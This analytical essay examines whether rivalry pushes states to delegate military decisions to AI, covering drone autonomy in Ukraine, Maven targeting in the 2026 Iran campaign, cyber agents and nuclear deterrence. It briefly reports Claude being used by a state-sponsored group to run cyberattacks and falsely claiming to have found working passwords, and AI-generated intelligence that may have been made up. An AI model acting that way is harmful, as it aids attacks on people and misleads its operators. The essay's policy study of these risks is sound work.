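Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, so checking an agreement would expose a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, for example with special hardware or digital watermarks. These markers could help a state tell a rival's weapons from its office software, but they wouldn't show whether an officer had to approve each attack.

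Some signs of how much a military delegates to AI are physical, such as how many drones each operator controls and whether the drones have a radio link. These signs reveal extreme delegation better than moderate delegation, and they are little help in predicting how much the military will delegate in the future. A rival planning for war has to assume that crews will switch on whatever automatic modes their weapons have.

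### How much fear it takes

A simple calculation shows how a government could end up delegating decisions to AI against its own wishes. Suppose two rival governments both prefer that humans stay in command on both sides. The invented numbers below show how much one government values each outcome.

| | The rival keeps humans in command | The rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep humans in command** | 4 | 0 |
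| **We delegate** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that its rival delegates. Keeping humans in command is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and delegating is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Delegating becomes the better choice once *p* is above one third. When *p* is just above one third, the government still thinks its rival will probably keep humans in command, and it would still prefer that both sides do so.

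The result depends heavily on the 0 assigned to keeping humans in command when the rival delegates. If that outcome were worth 1.5 instead, the government should delegate only when *p* was above two thirds. No government knows the true value, because no great powers have fought a war that would reveal it. A government that feared the value was 0 and thought its rival as likely as not to delegate would hand over command, even if the true value was 1.5 and it would have done better to wait.

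A government can adopt a technology out of fear because it overestimates the penalty for going without it, as in the South American battleship race, or because it overestimates its rival, as in the American "missile gap."

### Battleships that never fought each other

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that older ones looked obsolete. *Percepción de amenazas y estrategias de equilibrio* (Ventura De Marco, 2023) studies how Argentina reacted when the new type reached South America. Argentina and Chile had ended an earlier naval race in 1902 by settling their zones of influence and suspending naval purchases for five years, which left Argentina with the strongest navy in the region. But Brazil hadn't signed the agreement, and in 1907 it ordered two dreadnoughts from British shipyards, sooner than any country except Britain and the United States.

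Argentina ordered two as well. Ventura De Marco finds that it copied Brazil to restore the balance of power, and that Argentine agents spied on the ships that Brazil and Chile were building. Chile soon ordered two. None of these countries was copying a success, because none had seen a neighbour win a war with a dreadnought.

The dreadnoughts never fought each other, and the countries that went without them for a time don't seem to have suffered for it. Brazil's two entered service in 1910, several years before Argentina's were ready. Chile waited longer, because Britain took over its ships during the First World War and delivered the first only in 1920. For about five years Argentina had two dreadnoughts and Chile had none, but Argentina didn't attack. Brazil's ships became a threat to its own government in November 1910, when sailors angry about flogging seized both and threatened to shell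 Rio de Janeiro.

The ships may have helped keep the peace by deterring everyone, but that doesn't explain the peaceful years when only one side had them. Fear also wasn't the only motive for buying them. A dreadnought was the most impressive thing a navy could own, and Brazil wanted to be taken seriously as a power.

### The missile gap

Argentina knew how many ships Brazil had ordered, but American officials in the late 1950s knew much less about Soviet missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, which showed that it had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about how many missiles his factories could make. Late that year American intelligence officials estimated that the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the feared "missile gap" an issue in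 his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead and the fear of a Soviet lead was mistaken, but by then the US missile programme had backers who supported it regardless. The country still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the air force had asked for even more and had strong support in Congress.

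The two races suggest that fearful states spend more on arms when they can't see what their rivals have. Argentina could count Brazil's ships and order the same number, while American planners had to prepare for the most missiles the Soviets could plausibly have. Delegation to AI is closer to the missile case, and probably worse, because satellite photographs can't show how much authority a rival has given its software.

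In separate essays in Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. The missile gap supports Kreps's view that uncertainty is harmful, but better information ended that scare, and racing faster wouldn't have provided it.

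In both races, governments bought weapons out of fear but kept people in charge of them. The same could happen with AI, and a frightened government may find it easier to justify a large purchase of AI systems than to justify letting them give the orders.

### What officials say about the rival

American officials often present AI as a contest that the country can't afford to lose. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to preserve the country's military lead. In November 2026 Donald Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Trump also said that the United States was leading "by a lot", yet his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, insisted, "We must stay ahead." A country can evidently fear losing a lead as well as being behind, which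 is what the United States feared during the missile gap.

Bessent was talking mainly about cyberattacks. He called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. That argument supports building better AI, but not putting software in command of troops. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, came closer to delegation on 30 September, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

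China's leaders sound less competitive in public. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). China's 2019 defence white paper was blunter, warning of technological surprise and a widening gap between China's forces and the most advanced ones. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

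These statements show that rivalry is an acceptable reason to give for military AI, at least in Washington. They are poor evidence of how much rivalry influences decisions, because officials who wanted the technology for other reasons would probably say the same things.

### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the same day, without saying what they would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with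 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from his position before the September summit, when he posted that he had no intention of negotiating limits on AI development, according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a single shot by a drone, whereas "major military actions" might include only the start of a campaign. He later used the narrower version, saying that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Under that wording, a general could approve an offensive and let machines pick every target for a month. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, raises the same question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only the whole operation. "Involved"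 is also vague, since an officer who merely watches is involved in some sense.

The Chinese account is more general. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Yang and Wang (2026) report for Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate more, guard against the security risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. They attribute this to Xi alone and don't mention armed forces. They do report an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. Xi had also called for human control of AI in September, so his position hadn't visibly changed.

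According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work. Neither government has published definitions or a means of checking compliance.

There is still a reasonable case that the understanding shows the pressure to delegate is weak. If leaders believed that keeping humans in command would make them lose the next war, they would have little reason to endorse it in public, especially a leader as hostile to limits on AI as Trump had been. Bessent also said that staying ahead in AI and keeping humans involved in major operations were "two very different" matters. If he is right, a state can compete as hard as it likes in AI without giving up human command. The understanding also covers more than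 the statement Xi made with Joe Biden in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

The case that it shows little is stronger. There is no sign that either country was about to let software start a major operation on its own, so the leaders may have given up something they didn't want. If so, their promise doesn't show how much they would give up to keep it. Pressure is greatest in fast combat, which the promise may not cover. Liao thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Hegseth had announced his new command only seven weeks earlier, and Congress hasn't passed the bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement in the armed forces.

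One could even read the understanding as a sign of pressure, since states rarely renounce things they aren't tempted to do. In the calculation above, two governments that prefer human command would both gain from an agreement that lowered each one's estimate of *p*. The understanding could lower those estimates only slightly, because neither government can check whether the other is keeping to it. By contrast, when Argentina and Chile agreed to stop buying warships in 1902, each could check by counting the other's ships.

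## Learning in war, in peacetime and in intelligence work

Argentina bought battleships and the United States bought missiles out of fear, and neither ever found out how many it needed. An army at war learns much sooner what works, and so should spies and hackers, who act against their rivals every day. If competition pushes states to delegate decisions to AI, the push should be weakest in armies at peace and stronger in war and in intelligence and cyber work.

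### Why armies learn little in peacetime

An army may wait thirty years for a war to show whether its weapons and methods work, while a shop learns from each day's sales whether customers like what it offers. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly ever tested with a live warhead, partly to save money. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic trigger was unreliable, and its contact trigger often jammed on a square hit. Submarine crews complained from the first weeks of the war, but the Navy took until the autumn of 1943 to fix all three faults.

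Exercises could fill the gap, but organizers usually plan them around the units they want to train, and an early defeat would spoil the training. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid eavesdropping and sank sixteen American ships in a surprise missile attack. The organizers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do for the rest of the game.

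Legislatures set military budgets according to how threatened they feel, what the country can afford and which districts have arms factories, not according to whether the military wins. A defeat may even raise the budget, whereas a firm that loses its customers has less to spend.

Military AI has the same problem. Department of Defense officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that their policies didn't require them to collect lessons from buying AI. In another review, GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after troops began to use it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

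Weak feedback slows delegation, but it also hides mistakes in what an army has already delegated. For instance, soldiers had trouble following what the automated Patriot system was doing, but this became obvious only when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

### Who changes an army that isn't fighting

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen, the realist who explained the spread of the mass army, compares how the armed forces of Britain, France and Germany changed in the 1920s and 1930s. He argues that large organizations prefer predictable routines, so armed forces seldom innovate if civilians leave them alone. Civilian leaders intervene when they see a serious threat from abroad. Since they lack technical knowledge, they rely on mavericks, officers who disagree with their own service.

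Posen's best example is the Royal Air Force, whose leaders in the 1930s mainly wanted bombers. As Germany rearmed, ministers pressed for more fighters. They also backed the network of radar stations and control rooms that Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, was building. The network directed the fighters that won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

Stephen Peter Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that officers play the leading part in changing how militaries fight. Civilians can cut budgets and dismiss generals, but they can't get thousands of officers to practise a new kind of war if it ruins their careers. In Rosen's account, change starts when respected senior officers come to believe that the next war will be different. They then create posts and promotions for younger officers who learn to fight in the new way, and the change takes hold over about a generation as those officers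 rise. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's aviation bureau from 1921 to 1933, protected naval pilots' careers in this way, and a 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators. By 1941 the Navy had senior officers who knew how to use carriers.

Rosen disputes Posen's best example. British officers had worked on air defence since German airships and bombers attacked London in the First World War, so he thinks ministers only sped up a change that had already begun. He seems to be right about where the ideas came from, but the speed mattered because Britain needed the defence by 1940. Foreign threats probably explain how fast an armed force changes, and careers explain whether it can carry the change through.

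If Posen is right, a frightened government can push its forces into delegating decisions to AI within a few years, and American leaders are trying to do so. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth said that military AI would be a race, and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what people intend. A strategy he issued that month called for an "AI first" force, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. If Rosen is right, such orders will lead to many purchases, but lasting delegation will depend on whether officers who command heavily automated units become generals. On his timetable, that would take until the 2040s.

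### Learning under fire

Armed forces get evidence in war that they lack in peacetime, but they can be slow to accept it. In *Military Adaptation in War* (2011), the historian Williamson Murray studied cases from 1914 to 1973 and found that most armed forces try to make the war fit their prewar ideas, and give up those ideas only after heavy losses.

RAF Bomber Command, one of his cases, needed almost two years of war to learn that its bombers were missing their targets. The crews flew at night and reported hitting them. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, checked their reports against photographs from the aircraft. Of the crews who thought they had attacked the target, only about a third had come within five miles of it.

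Israel adapted much faster in 1973. On the third day of the war, its tanks attacked in Sinai with hardly any infantry, as they had successfully in 1967, and Egyptian soldiers destroyed many of them with guided missiles. Within days, Israeli units began to combine tanks with infantry and artillery. They had an advantage over the bomber crews because a tank crew knows at once when its attack has failed.

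An army will likewise learn quickly about AI where mistakes are easy to see. A drone pilot can see when the drone misses, but officers who use software to rank targets may never find out that a target they skipped mattered more than the ones they hit.

### Drones in Ukraine

Conditions for learning are unusually good in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both sides use small attack drones in enormous numbers, most of the drones send back video of their flights, and manufacturers can change the software within weeks.

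The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into the target through its camera. It needs a radio link, which the other side tries to jam. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, many of them to jamming. An FPV pilot often loses the signal in the last seconds of flight, when the drone is low, behind trees or hills, and close to the target's own jammer. Russian and Ukrainian engineers have tried several solutions, which differ in the decisions they leave to the machine.

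| Method | In use from about | What the machine decides | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | 2022 | How to keep the drone stable | What to attack, the route, and whether to break off |
| Onboard tracking | 2024 | How to steer the last few hundred metres | What to attack and when to let the software take over |
| Fibre-optic cable | 2024 | How to keep the drone stable | What to attack, the route, and whether to break off |
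| Automatic search | 2025 | Which object to attack and how to reach it | Where and when to send the drone, and what it should look for |

With onboard tracking, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows it and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. The pilot still decides to attack but cannot call the attack off once the link is lost, even if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

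In October 2024 Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters that most FPV drone units hit their targets with 30–50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that about 80% of drones with AI guidance would hit their targets. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, reported that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

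If Bondar's figures are right, the pressure to adopt tracking is very strong. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones used for each hit from about 6.7 to 1.3. If a drone costs $500 and the tracking equipment adds $100, the cost of each hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. Developers and officials have reasons to quote high rates, and they know more about the equipment than about how it performs across the whole front. But even if tracking only doubled the rate to 30%, a hit would cost $2,000, so the equipment would still pay for itself.

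Despite this, most drones still relied on their pilots. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, when its factories made roughly two million drones, so about one in 200 had such guidance. In 2025 the company Auterion was due to deliver 33,000 guidance kits, enough for fewer than one in 100 of the roughly 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy. Other companies sold similar equipment, so the true share was higher.

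Fibre-optic drones are one reason to doubt that jamming forces an army to delegate decisions to AI. Russia began to use them widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and radio jammers can't interrupt the signal in the cable. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it lets the pilot keep control until impact. Both armies therefore solved much of the jamming problem with a pilot still making the decisions.

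Automatic search delegates far more to software than onboard tracking does. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. A person sends such a drone to an area, and the software chooses the target. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, doubts that the method works well yet. He said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His figure doesn't contradict Bondar's, because with onboard tracking a pilot has already found the target.

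Camouflage and some other countermeasures against drones are cheap. Both armies hang nets over roads, weld cages onto vehicles and shoot at drones with shotguns. A net stops a drone whether a person or AI is steering it, so an army that delegates steering to AI loses part of its advantage once the enemy has had a few months to respond.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to detect objects in images and video. American forces now use a much broader version, the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. Maven puts satellite images, drone footage, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.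 In March 2025, NATO completed its purchase of a version for its operational headquarters, six months after setting out its requirements.

Maven recognizes objects less accurately than people do. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that its accuracy was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its great advantage is that it saves staff. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of the targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

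The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven had generated hundreds of the target coordinates. In March Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react" (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). His statement shows that AI helped to prepare decisions in the campaign, but not that software chose any target without an officer's approval.

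On the first day, an American missile hit a school in the town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under twelve, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years. People who knew the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame for failing to keep the data in Maven current.

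More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked. In September three senators asked for investigations, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish the failures it mentions. In November legal scholars were still drafting questions about AI targeting for Congress to ask the Pentagon (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026, *Questions for Congress*). Maven's part in the strike therefore remains unproven. Even if it played none, software that produces targets quickly from old data can spread one clerical error across many strikes.

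Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September made the broader criticism that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI can produce targets faster than anyone can verify them (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On this view, an officer asked to approve a strike can refuse it but may not have time to find a reason to.

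Whether that happens depends on how many people check the targets. Suppose a staff working twelve-hour shifts has to deal with 1,000 targets in a day. Two thousand people would have 24 hours of working time for each target, but twenty would have only about 14 minutes to confirm what it is, choose a weapon and look for civilians nearby. Central Command may have used far more than twenty people, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. But if an army uses Maven to shrink its staff, it can move from acting on human approval towards acting without it, even while its rules stay the same.

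The campaign is weak evidence that *rivalry* causes this. Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no comparable system, so American officers weren't speeding up to match an automated enemy. They were using a tool that let them hit more targets with fewer people.

### Intelligence, where mistakes stay hidden

Intelligence services work against their rivals in peacetime too, but they get quick feedback on only some of that work. They soon learn whether a collection method works, since an intercepted signal either yields messages or doesn't, but they may wait years to learn whether they have judged a rival's intentions correctly. American analysts took almost four years to correct their estimate of Soviet missiles, which are easier to assess than intentions because satellites can photograph them.

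Agencies have delegated most where the work is repetitive. American intelligence services already use AI to search satellite images and video for military objects, according to the Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*'s summary of projects that GAO reviewed. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses such images, said the agency had begun to send out some standardized reports produced without human involvement. In these cases a person still decides what to do about the information the software selects.

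An officer who acts on a report may be unable to tell that software made up part of it. The senators' letter cites a press report that American forces aborted an interdiction, an operation to stop something in transit, after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence containing AI-generated information that may have been made up. The senators were especially worried about such errors in reports that might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country. If the press report is correct, an AI system influenced a military decision though no one had authorized it to make one.

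### Cyber operations, where rivals fight every day

A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, and can try again in a minute. Defenders also get plenty of practice. There are too few people to meet the demand. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can carry out (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). If frequent competition leads to delegation anywhere, it should do so in cyber operations.

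Attackers have delegated a great deal to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also describes an emerging trend of AI agents (systems that take a series of actions by themselves) carrying out several stages of an attack with minimal human input.

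Defenders delegated simple decisions long before they had such agents. Spam filters and firewalls block millions of messages and connections, too many for people to approve each one. A wrong decision usually does little harm and is easy to reverse.

The American armed forces have been more careful with the new agents. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command began to build agents for a few cyber jobs, such as data engineering, and it has since mapped out a full protection team of agents, including network analysts. It uses or plans to use agents to run, defend and attack networks. But its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all this work still had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His staff check the agents' work daily and decide task by task what to let them do alone.

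Eubank intends to loosen these limits. By mid-October the Army had chosen two companies for Project Griffin, whose agents are meant to respond to intrusions so that a person doesn't have to rush to a keyboard. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, explained the project with a hypothetical in which thousands of autonomous attacks arrive at once. Still, Eubank said the main uncertainty was whether "we as humans" are ready to let an agent act, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that one Army official worried enemies could attack the agents themselves and leave the network worse off.

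GAO's October review of ten projects, chosen from 378 military uses of AI, allows a rough comparison between cyber work and combat. Cyber Command's project uses agents to bring data from different sources into one interface, and the Marine Corps is testing agents that help small units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters. Both projects use AI to advise people. Special Operations Command's project seems to delegate the most. It is meant to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously. In this small sample, the American forces haven't delegated more in cyber operations than in combat.

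The formal limits may not hold everywhere, because few people enforce them. The Pentagon office responsible for the safe use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Four of the ten project officials told GAO that their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles.

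The Army also has a reason to wait, because agents can save a lot of time without making decisions. The head of a Pentagon AI task force said that an agent had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He has an interest in the result, but if the saving is real, an officer could spend another five hours checking the work and still finish in a fifth of the original time.

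That reasoning fails when an attack takes seconds. Defense One (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expects tools that find and patch software flaws without human oversight to become standard, and wants the government to patch its own systems before adversaries get the same tools. Cyber defence is therefore where American forces are most likely to delegate more within a few years, because they can lose the network while waiting for approval, while a mistaken block is usually easy to undo. In most attacks on another country's networks, waiting for approval doesn't carry that risk, and a mistake is harder to undo because it could spread to hospitals or provoke retaliation.

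### Do smaller wars make states less careful?

The wars in Ukraine and Iran both involve a country that isn't a great power. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, an August 2026 paper that links such wars to riskier permissions for AI, covers wars like these as well as civil and proxy wars. Some of what it reports has been observed, such as the rise in drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. But according to the paper, human skill has spread from war zones so far, not AI.

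The paper hypothesizes that smaller wars make leaders feel more threatened, and that leaders who feel threatened give AI systems more information, more power to issue commands and more freedom to act without approval. It calls for evidence on both points, and describes its whole argument about losing control of AI as its most speculative. Another hypothesis is that wartime decisions to deploy AI are hard to reverse because armed forces build their equipment and routines around it.

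The paper also gives reasons why the effect might be small or even reversed. War could make commanders more cautious, since an unpredictable weapon can lose a battle or kill their own troops. Making a system safer may barely reduce its performance, in which case a commander in a hurry has no reason to skip the safety work. And competition between great powers might lead to the same permissions without any small war.

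Ukraine fits the hypothesis in part. Under the pressure of war, its forces let software steer drones into their targets, which they might never have done in peacetime. But they allowed this only narrowly and for a specific technical reason. The Iran campaign fits less well, because the United States used AI heavily in its targeting even though Iran posed little threat to American survival. A better test would follow one army from war into peace. If danger made Ukraine's commanders accept more automation, they should withdraw some of those permissions when the fighting stops. If they keep them, the equipment and habits of the war probably matter more than the danger did.

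## How nuclear deterrence weakens competitive pressure

American forces could attack Iran in February 2026 without fear of nuclear retaliation. They couldn't have attacked Russia or China in the same way, however good their targeting software, because either country could have destroyed American cities in reply. If nuclear weapons protect a country even when it fights badly, a nuclear-armed country can keep humans in command without risking its existence.

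### Losing the battle but keeping the country

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that two states with this capability no longer need to match each other's forces. The argument has four steps:

1. A state with only conventional weapons usually has to defeat an enemy's army before it can destroy the country behind it. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy cities without winning a battle first.
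2. It can therefore lose on the battlefield and still inflict far more damage than the winner hoped to gain.
3. The winner can't remove the danger by attacking the missiles, because it can't be sure of finding them all, and a few are enough.
4. The closer the winner comes to total victory, the more reason the loser has to fire. The winner therefore stops short of it.

Waltz argues that the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, even if retaliating would be pointless because it wouldn't bring back the defender's cities. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), adds that a small clash could escalate within hours even if neither government wanted it to. A country with better conventional forces therefore can't safely use them to push a nuclear rival out of places the rival cares deeply about.

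A simple calculation shows why the ratio of forces matters so little. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 90% of them. If a third of the remaining 30 fail or are shot down, 20 still arrive, two for each of the attacker's ten largest cities. In the Soviet Union, according to Waltz, the ten largest cities held 25% of industrial capacity and 25% of the urban population. The result is the same whether the attacker began with 300 warheads or 3,000, and whether its army is two or ten times as large as the defender's. Extra warheads help the attacker only if they destroy more than 90% of the country's warheads, and they can't hit missiles the attacker hasn't found.

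Nuclear deterrence also depends less on new technology than naval power did, because old battleships had to fight newer ones. Missiles don't fight missiles, so an old missile that can still reach its target deters about as well as a new one. Waltz makes an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. On this reasoning, a rival that lets AI command its army may win more battles, but the missiles on its opponent's submerged submarines remain just as destructive.

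No country has ever conquered a nuclear power, but this record is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. The nine countries with nuclear weapons have had them for roughly 500 country-years. If the weapons gave no protection, we would expect two state deaths in that time at the pre-1945 rate of violent state death, about 0.4% a year, and the chance of none would be about 14%. At the rate since 1945, about 0.04% a year, the chance of none would be 82%. The case for deterrence therefore depends mostly on the reasoning behind it and on how leaders behaved in crises.

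The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were "essentially irrelevant" to the long peace, because the memory of the Second World War would have kept the great powers from fighting anyway. Jervis answers that leaders can hope to win a conventional war quickly, as Germany did in 1939–40 and Israel did in 1967, but can't hope to profit from an all-out nuclear war. Jervis's argument would be stronger if AI made quick conventional victories more likely.

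### What is left of the pressure to delegate

If the argument is right, rivals can't safely destroy a nuclear power that refuses to delegate, so elimination can do little to spread delegation among nuclear powers. But nuclear weapons don't prevent decline. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991, and they didn't repair its economy or keep its republics together. A nuclear power that lagged in military AI could lose allies, influence or a war far from home. Its armed forces could also copy what worked in other countries' wars, as armed forces did before 1945.

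Deterrence should also weaken the pressure to delegate because a rival might. A government that prefers human command may still delegate because it fears what an automated rival could do to it. If nuclear weapons make the worst outcome a limited loss rather than conquest, the government can wait until it is more confident that the rival will delegate.

This is a problem for Rendall's version of selection, which acts mainly on great powers. *A Primer on Analyzing Nuclear Competitions* (2019) treats a secure second-strike force as part of what makes a state a great power in the nuclear era, since otherwise the leading state could disarm it. The article also describes great-power rivalry as lasting many decades. So the states that compete hardest for influence are also among the safest from conquest, and they can wait to see whether delegation works.

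### Why nuclear powers kept competing

The superpowers behaved as though comparing forces still mattered. The United States had about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, and the Soviet Union had around 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Waltz blames these buildups on human folly and American plans to fight at every level of violence. Jervis quotes a secret 1972 White House memorandum that defined a sufficient arsenal as one that would let the United States emerge from a nuclear war in better shape than the Soviet Union. He thinks this misses the point, because even the "winner" would regret having fought the war.

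Some scholars think a nuclear lead is worth having. Matthew Kroenig argues that the state with the larger arsenal can take more risks in a crisis, because it would suffer less in a war. McGinnis-Welsh, in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, rejects this argument and warns that it could restart an arms race the United States can't sustain. What governments believe matters more for delegation than which scholar is right. If governments compete for advantages that deterrence makes nearly useless, they may also delegate decisions to AI for equally poor reasons.

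Waltz expected newer nuclear powers to learn from the superpowers' waste and spend less on conventional forces. He thought that with a bomb, Pakistan, for example, could avoid a ruinous conventional arms race with India. But after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999 and attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025.

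According to Glenn Snyder's *stability-instability paradox*, published in 1965, the more confident two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer they feel fighting at lower levels. Jervis cites border skirmishes between Soviet and Chinese troops, and Syria's 1973 attack, which nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights even though Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then. In August 2024, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Nuclear powers also fight countries that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, Walt counts at least five significant American wars since 1945.

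Competition also continues through proxies and in places where attacks kill few people directly, such as computer networks and space. A missile can reach a satellite in low orbit in about ten minutes, which is a good reason to let software move the satellite out of the way. A mistaken move mostly wastes fuel. Letting software strike back at whoever fired the missile is riskier, especially if the satellites involved also watch for nuclear launches, because the other side could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

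The paradox therefore gives nuclear powers a reason both to delegate and not to. Faster decisions may help them in limited wars, but those wars are tolerable only while they stay limited. Waltz writes that between heavily armed nuclear states, controlling force becomes the main objective. Nuclear weapons reduce the harm a state suffers from deciding slowly, and they make a machine's mistakes more dangerous. A machine that won a skirmish by hitting the wrong headquarters could do its own side far more harm than losing the skirmish would.

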